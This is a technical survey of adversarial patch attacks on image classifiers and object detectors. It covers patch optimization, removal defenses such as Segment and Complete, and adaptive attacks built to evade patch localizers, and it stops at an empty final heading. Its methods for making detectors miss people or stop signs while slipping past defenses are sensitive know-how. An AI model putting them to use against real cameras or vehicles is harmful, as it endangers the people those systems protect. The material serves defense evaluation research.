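# Adversarial patches optimized to evade a known patch localizer

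## How patches attack vision models and how removal defenses respond

An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker has optimized to make a computer vision model err, while the rest of the image stays unchanged. Because the change is confined to one region, an attacker with no access to a camera's software can print the patch on a sticker, a T-shirt or a sheet of cardboard and put it in view. Attackers have used patches to make classifiers report objects that are not there, and to make object detectors, which locate and label objects in surveillance video or on the road ahead of a car, miss people and stop signs.

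Removal defenses find the patch, cover or repaint it, and pass the cleaned image to the task model, the model they protect. They are practical because the task model needs no retraining. But a patch that the defense misses stays in the image and keeps its effect. An attacker who knows how the defense finds patches can optimize one to both fool the task model and avoid detection, by making it faint, matching it to the texture around it, shrinking it, or breaking it into pieces. How much protection remains against such an attacker depends on what the attack optimizes and how one measures the damage.

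### The attack as an optimization

Most early attacks on image models changed every pixel by an amount too small to see. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) instead replaced part of the image with a visible patch. When they placed a printed sticker of the patch on a table next to a banana, the VGG16 classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

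Let $x$ be an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, $P$ the patch and $l$ its location. An applying function $A(x, l, P)$ pastes the patch into the image. *LaVAN* (2018), an early attack on classifiers, does this with a mask $m$ that equals 1 inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere:

$$A(x, l, P) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot P$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. With $h$ for the task model, $y$ for the correct output and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss that measures how far the model's output is from $y$, the attacker looks for

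$$\hat{P} = \arg\max_P \; \mathcal{L}(h(A(x, l, P)), y)$$

Training a network means adjusting its weights to make this loss small. The attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the patch to make the loss large. The standard tool is projected gradient descent, here run uphill:

$$P^{t+1} = \Pi\big(P^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_P \mathcal{L}(h(A(x, l, P^t)), y))\big)$$

At each step the attacker runs the model on the patched image and computes, for every patch pixel, whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss. The attacker then moves each pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in that direction and clips the result to the allowed range (the projection $\Pi$). *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) uses 200 steps of size 0.01, enough for a pixel to cross the whole brightness range twice.

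A patch optimized this way fits one image and one location. Brown and colleagues made a universal patch by maximizing the average probability of the target class over many images, locations, rotations and scales. A universal patch has to be larger, covering roughly 10% of the pixels to succeed about nine times in ten, while the *LaVAN* patches, each made for a single image, cover about 2%. Digital tests often use image-specific patches because they are the stronger attack, even though an attacker could not print a new patch for every camera frame.

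### Classifiers and detectors

An attacker has far more outputs to corrupt in an object detector, which returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, than in a classifier, which returns one label for the whole image. Some detectors, such as YOLO, predict all the boxes in a single pass, while others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each one. In *DPATCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2018) put Brown and colleagues' toaster patch into a street scene and found that Faster R-CNN still recognized everything. They attributed this to the roughly 20,000 regions the detector classifies per image. Their own patch attacks the box coordinates and the class labels together. A version 20 pixels square in the corner of the image cut Faster R-CNN's accuracy score on a standard test set from 75.10% to 0.98%.

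Attacks on detectors have two main goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that does not exist. These names come from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) uses "disappearance" and "creation" for much the same pair. The goal affects what removal can achieve. In an appearing attack, the patch is the false object, so covering it solves the problem. In a typical hiding attack, the patch sits on the person it hides, so blacking it out also covers part of the person, and the detector must recognize them from what is left.

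A much-copied loss for hiding people, due to Thys and colleagues, appears in Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, as

$$L = L_{obj} + \alpha L_{tv} + \beta L_{nps}$$

which the attacker minimizes. The first term is the detector's highest confidence that an object is present. The second, total variation, grows with the differences between neighboring pixels, and the third penalizes colors that a printer cannot reproduce. Both extra terms are there to help the patch survive printing, and nothing in the formula refers to a defense.

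### A removal defense in four steps

The first component is the localizer, which takes in the image and gives every pixel or small window a score for how likely it is to belong to a patch. A detection threshold then turns the scores into a binary mask $\hat{M}$, with 1 for "patch" and 0 for "keep". Next the defense removes the masked area, in the simplest case by blacking it out:

$$\hat{x} = x \odot (1 - \hat{M})$$

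Finally the task model runs on $\hat{x}$ instead of $x$.

Defenses differ at each stage. Segment and Complete sets its threshold at 0.5, then applies shape completion before removal, extending a partial mask to every full patch shape consistent with it. Some defenses fill the hole with a fixed color. Others repaint it from the surrounding pixels, including *Jedi*, in which Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) point out that the repair only has to disable the patch, not restore the original picture. Every defense has to trade off missing patches at a high threshold against erasing parts of the scene at a low one. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues show that recent defenses erase faces and shop windows along with the patch, damage that may not affect a pedestrian detector's score.

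Localizers differ most in how their scores are produced. A segmenter is a neural network trained on patched images to output, for each pixel, the probability that it belongs to a patch. Segment and Complete uses a segmenter. What a segmenter detects depends on the patches in its training data, and because it is differentiable, an attacker who has a copy can compute gradients through it.

Other defenses instead use a fixed statistic that their designers expect to be unusual inside a patch. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) computes how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, averages this over overlapping 15-by-15 blocks, and treats blocks above a threshold as suspect. It then dims the suspect pixels in proportion to the local change instead of erasing them. Jedi measures Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in a window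 with brightness level $i$. Entropy is near zero for a blank wall and near the maximum for random noise. Jedi also contains a small trained network, but uses it only to fill out the shape of the mask. *PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses no attack data and relies on two contrasts between a patch and its surroundings, one in meaning and one in image quality.

### Why early patches were easy to find

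These statistics worked because the basic attack is not optimized to avoid them. Its loss rewards only fooling the task model, and its pixels may take any value in the allowed range. The optimizer can therefore push colors to their extremes and give neighboring pixels very different values. Because the patch replaces the pixels beneath it, it also leaves a hard seam wherever it doesn't match the surrounding image. Brown and colleagues describe their patch as far more salient to the network than real objects, and think that is why it works.

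Tarchoun and colleagues measured one of these traces, entropy, in 50-by-50-pixel windows cut from natural photographs and from a collection of adversarial patches. Mean entropy was at least about 30% higher in the patches. They also tracked a patch's entropy during optimization. The patch began as a uniform image, soon passed the average entropy of natural images, and ended close to that of pure noise. Bunzel, Siwakoti and Klause (2023) likewise built a localizer on the observation that patches are high-entropy regions full of edges and detail.

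Removal appears to work very well against patches like these. A 42-by-42-pixel *LaVAN* patch cut the accuracy of an undefended ImageNet classifier from 75.61% to 11.00%, and Naseer and colleagues' smoothing brought it back to 70.90%. This result doesn't establish whether an effective patch must have sharp pixel changes, or whether these patches had them only because the loss didn't penalize them. Brown and colleagues had already disguised a patch as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign and kept much of its effectiveness, which suggests that attackers have some freedom to change a patch's appearance, at least to disguise it from people.

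In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) tested the smoothing defense against attacks that ignored it and attacks that accounted for it. When the attack ignored the defense, they largely reproduced its published strength, with 78% accuracy against a 42-by-42 patch. When they included the smoothing step in computing the attack's gradients, accuracy fell to 14% with the same classifier and patch size, and to 3% with a 60-by-60 patch. They also tested digital watermarking, an older defense that masks dense regions in a map of the classifier's loss gradients. An attack that accounted for this defense reduced accuracy from 56% to 13%, again with the same classifier and a 42-by-42 patch.

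Liang and colleagues built a localizer that grays out the pixels that contribute most to the "person" score. It exposed 46 of 50 people whom a patch had hidden from YOLO. They then wrote an attack that adjusts the patch to lower those contributions, and the new patches evaded the defense. They call the cue their localizer relied on "attack-specific".

### What the attacker knows

An attack is non-adaptive if the attacker optimizes the patch against the task model alone and ignores the defense. It is adaptive if knowledge of the defense enters the design, and white-box adaptive if the attacker also has the parameters of the task model and the localizer. (Usage varies: in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), "adaptive" describes a patch that grows when the attack stalls, and has nothing to do with a defense.)

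These categories follow Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which studied whole-image attacks rather than patches. Their zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists. Their limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of defense and how it was trained, but has to train a substitute copy and hope that an attack on the copy also works on the original. Their perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detection methods they examined. They regard the zero-knowledge test as a minimum, because a defense that fails it will also fail the others, but passing it is very little evidence that a defense works.

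Assuming white-box access is reasonable because many of these defenses have public code, and a defense that is safe only while its workings stay secret has a weaker kind of security. The white-box result is therefore the figure to plan on, though a real attacker may well be less successful.

### Measuring what survives

Average precision (AP) is the usual score for detectors. A detection counts as correct if its class is right and its box overlaps a true box enough, usually with an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Going through the detections from most to least confident, one plots precision (the share of detections so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). AP is the area under that curve for one class, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over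 all classes. Higher scores are better for the defender. For classifiers, the equivalent score is accuracy on attacked images.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker still achieves their goal after the defense has run. The rate depends on the definition of that goal. For a set of photographed patches, Segment and Complete counts a success when the detector reports the attacker's target class with confidence above 0.30 in a box whose IoU with the patch is at least 0.10. Stricter cut-offs would give lower rates for the same photographs.

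Mask overlap is the IoU between the localizer's predicted mask and the true patch area. The score for a set of images depends on how they are combined. If a localizer perfectly covers a patch of 10,000 pixels in one image and entirely misses a patch of 100 pixels in another, pooling all the pixels gives an IoU of 99%, while averaging the two images' scores gives 50%. Pooling therefore overstates how well a defense works when it misses small patches. For this reason, *False Positives Matter* also reports the share of patches that are at least half covered by the mask, and the share of masked pixels that lie outside any patch.

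Even a well-averaged mask overlap can't replace the task model's score as a measure of a defense. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine removal-type defenses on the same attacks. NAPGuard had the most accurate masks, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, whose masks were only average.

To compare defenses tested on different models and datasets, one can ask what fraction of the apparent benefit is still there once the attacker adapts. Call this the share of robustness retained:

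$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{score under adaptive attack} - \text{undefended score}}{\text{score under non-adaptive attack} - \text{undefended score}}$$

The undefended score is the task model's score on attacked images with no defense in place. For example, a hypothetical detector might have an mAP under attack of 20% without a defense, 60% with the defense against a non-adaptive attack, and 30% with the defense against an adaptive one. The defense adds 40 points against the non-adaptive attack but only 10 against the adaptive one, so the share retained is 10/40, or 25%. The formula also works for attack success rates, because both differences change sign, so the ratio stays positive.

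The ratio depends on the strength of the adaptive attack, so a high ratio can mean either a strong defense or a weak attack. Naseer and colleagues tested their smoothing against an adaptive method of the time and reported that it resisted well. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) found that the same defense lost about seven percentage points to an adaptive attack on another classifier, compared with 64 in the attack by Chiang and colleagues. A ratio above 100% suggests that the adaptive attack was too weak, since an attacker who knows the defense could always use the non-adaptive patch instead.

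The ratio is also unreliable when the non-adaptive gain is small. If the invented defense had raised mAP only from 20% to 22%, an adaptive score of 21% would give a share of 50%, and a score of 19% would give −50%. That two-point difference between runs may be noise. Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 73.48% with no defense and 73.47% with Segment and Complete against one set of patches that a generative model had made to look like ordinary pictures. Because the defense added no robustness there, any percentage computed from those figures would be meaningless.

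## Optimizing one patch against two models

An adaptive attacker needs a loss that gradient steps can reduce and that covers two aims, fooling the task model and keeping the patch from being removed. Much of what researchers know about such losses comes from earlier work on whole-image attacks that had to fool both a classifier and a separate detector of adversarial examples. The methods carry over to patches, but the success rates may not, because those detectors only had to accept or reject an image, while a localizer has to find the right pixels.

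### What counts as success

The attacker succeeds if the task model still errs after the defense removes the masked region. The mask can fail in three ways that allow this. It can be empty because every patch pixel scored below the detection threshold. It can cover only part of the patch and leave enough exposed to fool the task model. Liu and colleagues show adaptive patches that their segmenter only partly found, and shape completion is meant to cover the rest. Finally, the mask can fall on a real object, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign, which the defense then erases.

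Masks on real objects do some harm even without an attacker. Zheng and colleagues measured an average person AP of 92.70% across eleven undefended detectors on images without patches. It fell to 89.41% with NutNet and 86.64% with a version of Local Gradients Smoothing that fills in the suspect area, and they report that both tend to mistake background for a patch. Segment and Complete had no effect on the same images. An attacker who provoked such masks on purpose could presumably do more damage, but clean-image scores don't measure how much.

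### Three forms of the objective

Write $L(P)$ for the task model's loss on the patched image with no defense in place, $g(P)$ for the localizer's score on the patch (say, the highest score of any patch pixel), and $\tau$ for the detection threshold. The simplest joint objective is a weighted sum:

$$\max_P \; L(P) - \lambda \, g(P)$$

To optimize one patch against both the task model and the localizer, the attacker needs a gradient from each model and a value for $\lambda$, which sets how much task loss to give up for a lower localizer score.

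A constrained problem describes the attacker's needs more exactly:

$$\max_P \; L(P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(P) < \tau$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a patch that scores 0.49 escapes removal just as completely as one that scores 0.01, so the attacker gains nothing by lowering the score further. But the constraint that the score stay below the threshold $\tau$ is hard to enforce. An attacker can keep pixel values between 0 and 1 by clipping them after each step, but no comparably simple operation brings a neural network's score for the patch back below $\tau$. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* that swapping the objective and the constraint doesn't help, because both involve a neural network.

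Attackers therefore approximate the constraint. Carlini and Wagner used a penalty against a detector that flagged images whose internal features were unlike those of the training images. The penalty, $\max(\text{score} - \text{target}, 0)$, drops to zero once the image passes. They attacked in two phases, first making an ordinary adversarial example and then adjusting it until the detector accepted it, which let them use a different weight in each phase. The attack worked on handwritten digits, but the average size of the change rose from 2.05 on an unprotected network to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice.

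The last form drops the separate localizer term and attacks the output of the whole pipeline:

$$\max_P \; \mathcal{L}\big(h(R(A(x, l, P))), y\big), \qquad R(x) = x \odot (1 - \hat{M}(x))$$

An end-to-end attack has no weight to tune, and its loss rises whenever the final output gets worse, for any reason. It can therefore produce a patch that succeeds by causing the real object to be masked, whereas the other two objectives only lower the localizer's score on the patch.

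*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr et al., 2020) recommends starting from this form and adding extra loss terms only where necessary. One of its thirteen re-tests, of a defense that blended each input with randomly chosen images before classifying it, shows how much this can matter. Under an attack that ignored the blending, accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 42.5% when no blending was used. The adaptive attack in the defense's original paper lowered the 63.4% to about 57%. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the gradient through the blending step itself, accuracy fell to 43.9%. The defense therefore kept about 69% of the accuracy gained from blending in the original adaptive test, but only 7% in the re-test.

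### Getting a gradient through the threshold

An end-to-end attack on a removal defense faces an obstacle that blending does not create. A patch pixel can affect the cleaned image $\hat{x}$ directly, if it is unmasked, or indirectly, by changing the mask:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}_i}{\partial x_j} = (1 - \hat{M}_i)\,\delta_{ij} \; - \; x_i \frac{\partial \hat{M}_i}{\partial x_j}$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same pixel and 0 otherwise. Once the mask covers the whole patch, the first term is zero for every patch pixel. The second is zero as well, because a small change in a score almost never moves it across the threshold. The gradient vanishes, and an attack that starts from a fully detected patch never moves.

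The usual remedy is to keep the hard threshold on the forward pass and replace it with something smoother when computing gradients. The straight-through estimator replaces it with the identity function, so anything that lowers a pixel's score counts as lowering its mask value. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and warns that the estimate is biased and that its sign is reliable only for a single layer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, extended it into backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs a component that is hard to differentiate unchanged on the forward pass and substitutes a similar, differentiable function on the backward pass. Using the substitute in both directions worked far less well or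 not at all. Liu and colleagues used the straight-through estimator to attack their own pipeline. Tramèr and colleagues caution that BPDA suits components that are already almost differentiable, not arbitrary ones.

Even with this repair, the starting point probably matters. When the patch is fully masked, the remaining gradient measures whether uncovering a given pixel would raise the task loss. For a random patch, uncovering any one pixel would hardly raise it, so it seems sensible to start from a patch that already fools the undefended model, much as Carlini and Wagner did in their two-phase attack.

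### How a weighted sum goes wrong

The weighted sum fails most obviously when $\lambda$ is badly chosen. If $\lambda$ is too small, the patch fools the task model but the defense removes it, and if it is too large, the patch evades the localizer but does not fool the task model. In both cases the attack over-satisfies one requirement while still failing the other, a general problem that Bryniarski and colleagues call perturbation waste. Trying many values of $\lambda$ helps, but they note that the same value has to work at both the start and the end of the search, and there may be no such value.

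*DisPatch* (2025), which proposes a defense built on diffusion models (a type of image generator), reports an adaptive attack that adds an evasion loss with weight $\alpha$ to the original attack loss. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the patches were already much less effective against the undefended YOLOv3 detector, which scored an mAP of 76.1% against one type of patch and 76.5% against another. Raising $\alpha$ weakened them further. None evaded the defense, which raised mAP above 90% for the first type and above 84% for the second. This result is difficult to interpret. It could mean that no patch both fools the detector and evades the defense well, or that a weighted sum was a poor way to look for one.

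A combined loss can fail in a subtler way when its parts have different scales. Carlini and Wagner attacked a detector that ran a classifier repeatedly with random parts switched off and flagged images on which the predictions varied. Their first loss combined classifier and detector in one function, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. They attributed this to the detector's use of probabilities, which change by several orders of magnitude during an attack, while the raw outputs behind them (logits) usually change by only one, so no constant could balance the two parts. With a new loss built from logits, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

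An attacker can make the same mistake with a patch segmenter, which also outputs probabilities. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. If the attacker puts the raw probability in the loss, the localizer term therefore has little effect on the gradient where the segmenter assigns the patch a probability near 1. The sign step in the standard patch attack makes this worse because it keeps only the direction of change for each pixel. Wherever the task gradient is larger in magnitude than $\lambda$ times the localizer gradient, the localizer has no influence on the step.

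A loss that is easy to optimize can also favor the wrong patch. Suppose the attacker minimizes the average localizer score over the patch, and the defense masks pixels that score above a threshold $\tau = 0.5$. A patch whose pixels all score 0.4 has an average of 0.4 and stays entirely unmasked. A patch with half its pixels at 0.6 and half at 0 has a lower average, 0.3, but half of it is masked. Penalizing only the excess above the threshold, $\sum_i \max(s_i - \tau, 0)$ for pixel scores $s_i$, ranks the two correctly.

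Tramèr and colleagues call losses like the average *inconsistent*, and found them in several published evaluations. One defense had a separate detector for each class and used only the detector for the class the classifier predicted. The attack in its original evaluation optimized against detectors that didn't affect the decision. Choosing a target class in advance and attacking only the relevant detector cut accuracy from 30% to 11%.

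### Projecting out the conflict

Even a consistent, well-scaled loss can stall if the two gradients pull against each other. Each step that strengthens the patch makes it easier to find, the next step hides it again, and the search goes back and forth. Bryniarski and colleagues tried two remedies. Selective gradient descent follows one gradient at a time: the classifier's until the classifier errs, then the detector's for as long as the error lasts. No step goes to a classifier that is already fooled, but each step can still undo the last. Orthogonal projected gradient descent also removes from each step the part that would change the other model's score. For a step on the task loss, that gives

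$$d = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L \cdot \nabla g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2} \, \nabla g$$

(The update rule printed in their paper, and reprinted in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), has the two gradients in the projection the wrong way round under the usual notation. The accompanying text, which requires a step orthogonal to the detector's gradient, matches the formula here.)

A patch with two adjustable values might have a task gradient of $(3, 4)$ and a localizer gradient of $\nabla g = (0, 1)$. Raising the second value helps fool the task model but also raises the localizer's score. The dot product of the gradients is 4 and the localizer gradient has length 1, so the projection subtracts $4 \times (0, 1)$ and leaves $d = (3, 0)$. This step has length 3, which is 60% of the full task gradient's length of 5. The localizer's score does not change to first order, because $d \cdot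 \nabla g = 0$.

In the same example, a weighted sum with a fixed weight $\lambda$ takes the step $(3, 4 - \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 1$, the step is $(3, 3)$, and the localizer's score still rises. With $\lambda = 10$, it is $(3, -6)$, which changes the task loss at a rate of $3 \times 3 + 4 \times (-6) = -15$, so the patch gets weaker. With $\lambda = 4$, it equals the projected step. Projection amounts to a weighted sum whose weight the attacker recalculates from the gradients at every step.

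After projection, the attacker keeps a fraction of the task gradient equal to the sine of the angle between the two gradients. A 100-by-100 color patch has 30,000 adjustable values, and projection removes only one direction among them. The attacker therefore loses little of the task gradient unless the two gradients nearly line up, which would happen if the localizer responded to the same features that make the patch work.

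The guarantee also holds only to first order. A large step can raise the localizer's score through curvature, and clipping the pixels or taking signs can change the step's direction. For example, with a localizer gradient of $(1, 2)$, the projected step $(0.8, -0.4)$ becomes $(1, -1)$ after taking signs, which is no longer orthogonal to the gradient.

Strict projection can also discard useful parts of a step. If the localizer gradient were $(0, -1)$, the full step $(3, 4)$ would both strengthen the patch and lower its localizer score, so there would be no reason to cut it to $(3, 0)$. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), which uses projection to train one network on several tasks, avoids this by projecting only when two tasks' gradients conflict, meaning that the angle between them exceeds 90 degrees. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that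 this method depends on projecting in random order, and suggests that removing the conflicting part may therefore not always be right.

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their two methods on four published detectors of whole-image attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a chosen wrong label and went undetected. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range, and the detectors were set to flag 5% of clean images. The "earlier result" is the success rate from each detector's original evaluation.

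| Detector | Earlier result | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

All four detectors had looked strong until the optimization method changed. Projection was not always the better method, since alternating between the two gradients succeeded more than twice as often against Dense Layer Analysis. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack blindly to new defenses.

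### The localizer's own score or a stand-in

The methods above assume that $g$ is the localizer's own score. Many attacks on patch defenses instead use a proxy penalty on a visible property that the attacker expects localizers to respond to. *You Cannot Easily Catch Me* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2021) penalizes the patch's area and its mismatch with the surrounding texture. Capping entropy serves the same purpose against a localizer that measures entropy. *IAP* (2025) makes inconspicuous patches using only the target classifier, then tests them against six defenses.

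A proxy needs no access to the localizer and might work against several at once. But a smooth patch may still trigger a segmenter that reacts to something other than roughness, and a strict smoothness penalty may rule out rough patches that the segmenter would have missed.

Zheng and colleagues used both approaches in one benchmark. Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard are differentiable, so the researchers put those models' outputs directly into the loss. They could not backpropagate through the Segment Anything Model, the large general-purpose segmentation network that PAD relies on, so they constrained the patch to match its surroundings in meaning and appearance. Against Local Gradients Smoothing, they added a smoothness term, whereas Chiang and colleagues had differentiated through the smoothing step.

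Zheng and colleagues found that, among the defenses that detect or segment patches, only PAD was largely unaffected. One explanation they offer is that gradients through such a complex model are hard to optimize. This is a weak reason to trust PAD. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading 2018 conference and found that seven depended on missing or misleading gradients. They got around six of those completely and the seventh in part. Zheng and colleagues also suggest that suppressing the traits a defense looks for makes a patch less effective. If that is true of every effective patch, a better optimizer won't overcome it. Their test of PAD doesn't show which explanation is right, because the attack never used PAD's own score.

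An attacker facing a hand-built statistic doesn't always need a proxy. The steganalysis detector in the table counts how often particular differences between neighboring pixels follow one another, and this count has no useful gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues wrote a differentiable version of the count, trained a small network on it, and used that network's gradients.

Patches optimized without a proxy can also transfer to other localizers. *SpaNN* (2025) describes an attack optimized to evade its own patch detector. The patches also evaded the other detectors in the comparison, which the attack had not targeted. They reduced detection by versions of Jedi and Themis well below what those defenses' own papers had reported for adaptive attacks. However, the same patches were less effective against the task model. *SpaNN* notes that ObjectSeeker, one of the other detectors, detects patches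 less often when they do less harm. A high evasion rate therefore means little unless the patch still fools the task model.

### When no evading patch exists

These methods can succeed only if some patch both fools the task model and evades the localizer. Suppose the attacker can adjust only the contrast $c$ of a fixed pattern, from 0 to 1. The patch fools the task model when $4c \geq 3$, so $c$ must be at least 0.75. If the localizer flags any contrast of 0.8 or more, every contrast from 0.75 up to 0.8 works, and a weighted sum that settles at 0.6 has missed this range. If the localizer flags any contrast of 0.5 or more, no contrast works, whatever the choice of weight or projection. A contrast of 0.4 is harmless, 0.9 gets the patch removed, and 0.6 fails on both counts. A defender who accepts more false masks can rule out every contrast this way by lowering the detection threshold.

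Suppose the attacker can also adjust a second value, $b$, which affects the task model but not the localizer, such as the arrangement of the pattern at fixed contrast. The patch works when $3b + 4c \geq 3$, and evading the localizer still requires $c < 0.5$. The gradients are the same as in the earlier example. Setting $b = 0.5$ and $c = 0.4$ gives $1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1$, so the patch works and evades the localizer. The projected step $(3, 0)$ increases $b$ without changing $c$, so it strengthens the patch's effect on the task model without making the patch easier to localize.

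Extra dimensions usually help the attacker because each is another chance to find a change that affects the two models differently. If both models were linear and the values could grow without limit, an evading patch would exist unless the two gradients pointed in exactly the same direction. But real pixel values are limited. If $b$ could not exceed 0.3, the attacker could reach at most just under $0.9 + 2 = 2.9$ with $c$ below 0.5, and the window would be closed again. A smaller patch and the need to survive printing both tighten such limits. A localizer that responded to every feature the task model is vulnerable to would leave the attacker no useful direction. Zheng and colleagues in effect propose this when they say that hiding a patch's traits weakens it.

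An attacker can miss a narrow range of inputs that pass two tests and wrongly conclude that none exist. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a detector with two opposed tests, which rejected an image if noise changed its prediction too much or if it took too many steps to push the image across a decision boundary. They made a confidently misclassified image and looked for a way to blend it with the original that passed both tests. Trying 1,000 evenly spaced proportions sometimes found nothing, because the proportion that worked was below one in ten thousand. A binary search found it, and accuracy on small images fell to 0% with none of the attacks detected. A failed search therefore leaves open the possibility that a better one would succeed, and ruling that out takes a proof that covers every patch the attacker could make.

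## What can be proved about a mask under attack

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for shape completion, the step in Segment and Complete between the segmenter and the removal of the patch. If the error in the segmenter's mask stays within a set limit, no part of the patch escapes removal. They have no proof about how large an attacker can make that error.

### Completing a partial mask

Let $\hat{M}$ be the segmenter's mask after thresholding and $M$ the true mask of an $s \times s$ patch. The Hamming distance $d_H(\hat{M}, M)$ counts the pixels on which the two disagree, so it adds the patch pixels that the segmenter missed to the clean pixels that it marked by mistake. The guarantee is that the completed mask covers every pixel of the patch whenever

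$$\frac{d_H(\hat{M}, M)}{s^2} \leq \gamma$$

Suppose the defender knows that the patch is a square of side $s$, but not where it is. The algorithm tries that square at every position in the image, keeps each square whose distance from the segmenter's mask $\hat{M}$ is at most $\gamma s^2$, and masks the union of the squares it kept. If the segmenter's error is within that limit, the true square is among those kept, so the union contains it. The argument does not depend on how the segmenter works or what the patch contains. No smaller mask could guarantee this, because any of the kept squares might be the real patch. When several sizes are possible, Liu and colleagues take the union over the sizes too.

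The difficulty is choosing $\gamma$. If it is too low, no candidate qualifies and the patch stays in the image. If it is too high, the mask swallows much of the scene. At $\gamma = 1$ it would black out the whole image even when the segmenter had marked nothing, because an empty mask is at a distance of exactly $s^2$ from every candidate. The algorithm therefore starts strict and loosens the limit step by step:

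$$\gamma_t = 1 - 0.9 \cdot 0.7^{\,t-1}, \qquad t = 1, \dots, 15$$

The first values are 0.1, 0.37 and 0.559, and the last is about 0.9939. The search stops at the first step that produces a mask. If none of the 15 steps produces one, the defense treats the image as having no patch.

### Two worked cases

The following cases are calculated from the published algorithm, not taken from reported attacks. If a segmenter mask has $N$ marked pixels and $o$ of them lie inside a candidate square of side $s$, the distance between the mask and the square is $s^2 + N - 2o$.

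In the first case, the defender knows that the patch is 100 by 100 pixels, and the segmenter marks $N$ pixels, all inside it. The distance to the true square is $10{,}000 - N$. At the last step, $\gamma_{15} = 0.993896$, so the true square qualifies if $10{,}000 - N \leq 9{,}938.96$. This requires at least 62 marked pixels, or 0.62% of the patch. With 61, shape completion returns nothing. Stopping early does no harm, because no other square of that size can contain more marks than the true one, so the true square qualifies whenever any candidate does.

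Because of this tolerance, the mask also covers clean pixels. If the 62 marks all fall within an 8-by-8 block, every 100-by-100 square containing the block qualifies, and the union of these squares is a square of side 192, with about 3.7 times the area of the patch.

In the second case the patch is the same, but the defender allows sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels, as Liu and colleagues did on COCO, a common object detection dataset. The segmenter marks only a 25-by-25 block in one corner of the patch. At the first step, with $\gamma = 0.1$, a 25-pixel candidate may differ from the marked block on at most 62.5 pixels. The square that matches the block exactly qualifies, and so do the four squares shifted by one pixel up, down, left or right, which each differ on 50 pixels. A square shifted diagonally by one pixel differs on 98, so it fails. No larger square qualifies, since even the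 best 50-pixel candidate differs on 75% of its area.

So the search stops immediately, with a mask that covers 675 of the patch's 10,000 pixels and leaves the other 93.25% in the image. The true square is at a distance of 93.75% and would not have qualified until step nine. The first result also fails when several sizes are allowed, because the same 62 clustered marks would stop the search at step eight, on 25-pixel squares, with at least 80% of the patch still exposed.

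When the patch's size is unknown, the whole procedure has only the guarantee of its first step. If the segmenter's error is at most 10% of the patch's area, the true square qualifies at that step and the mask covers it. Above 10%, the search can stop on the wrong squares. For a 100-by-100 patch, the guarantee therefore tolerates 1,000 wrong pixels, compared with 9,938 in the first case.

### Why this does not certify the defense

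To turn the guarantee into a certificate, someone would have to show that no patch pushes the segmenter past the limit:

$$\max_P \; d_H\big(\hat{M}(A(x, l, P)), M\big) \leq \gamma s^2$$

This is a worst-case claim about a neural network. *RADAP* (2023), which proposes a face recognition defense with a trained segmenter, acknowledges that the segmenter makes a theoretical proof challenging. An adaptive attacker tries to increase the distance on the left, which grows by one for each patch pixel whose score falls below 0.5.

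The second case suggests that an attacker may not need to empty the mask. A few marks in the wrong place could be enough if they stop the search early. Liu and colleagues tried three attacks on shape completion, but none aims for such a mask. The strongest leaves the search over $\gamma$ out of its gradient, because estimating a gradient through the search generally made the attack weaker. The 44.0% mAP they report under this attack, for 100-by-100 patches on COCO, was therefore measured against only one optimizer. Perhaps no patch can control the segmenter's output that precisely and still fool the detector, but their tests don't establish this.

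Even a mask that covers the whole patch can hide the object beneath it. *PatchZero* (2022), another defense that segments and repaints patches, also reports this failure.

### Masking every place a patch could be

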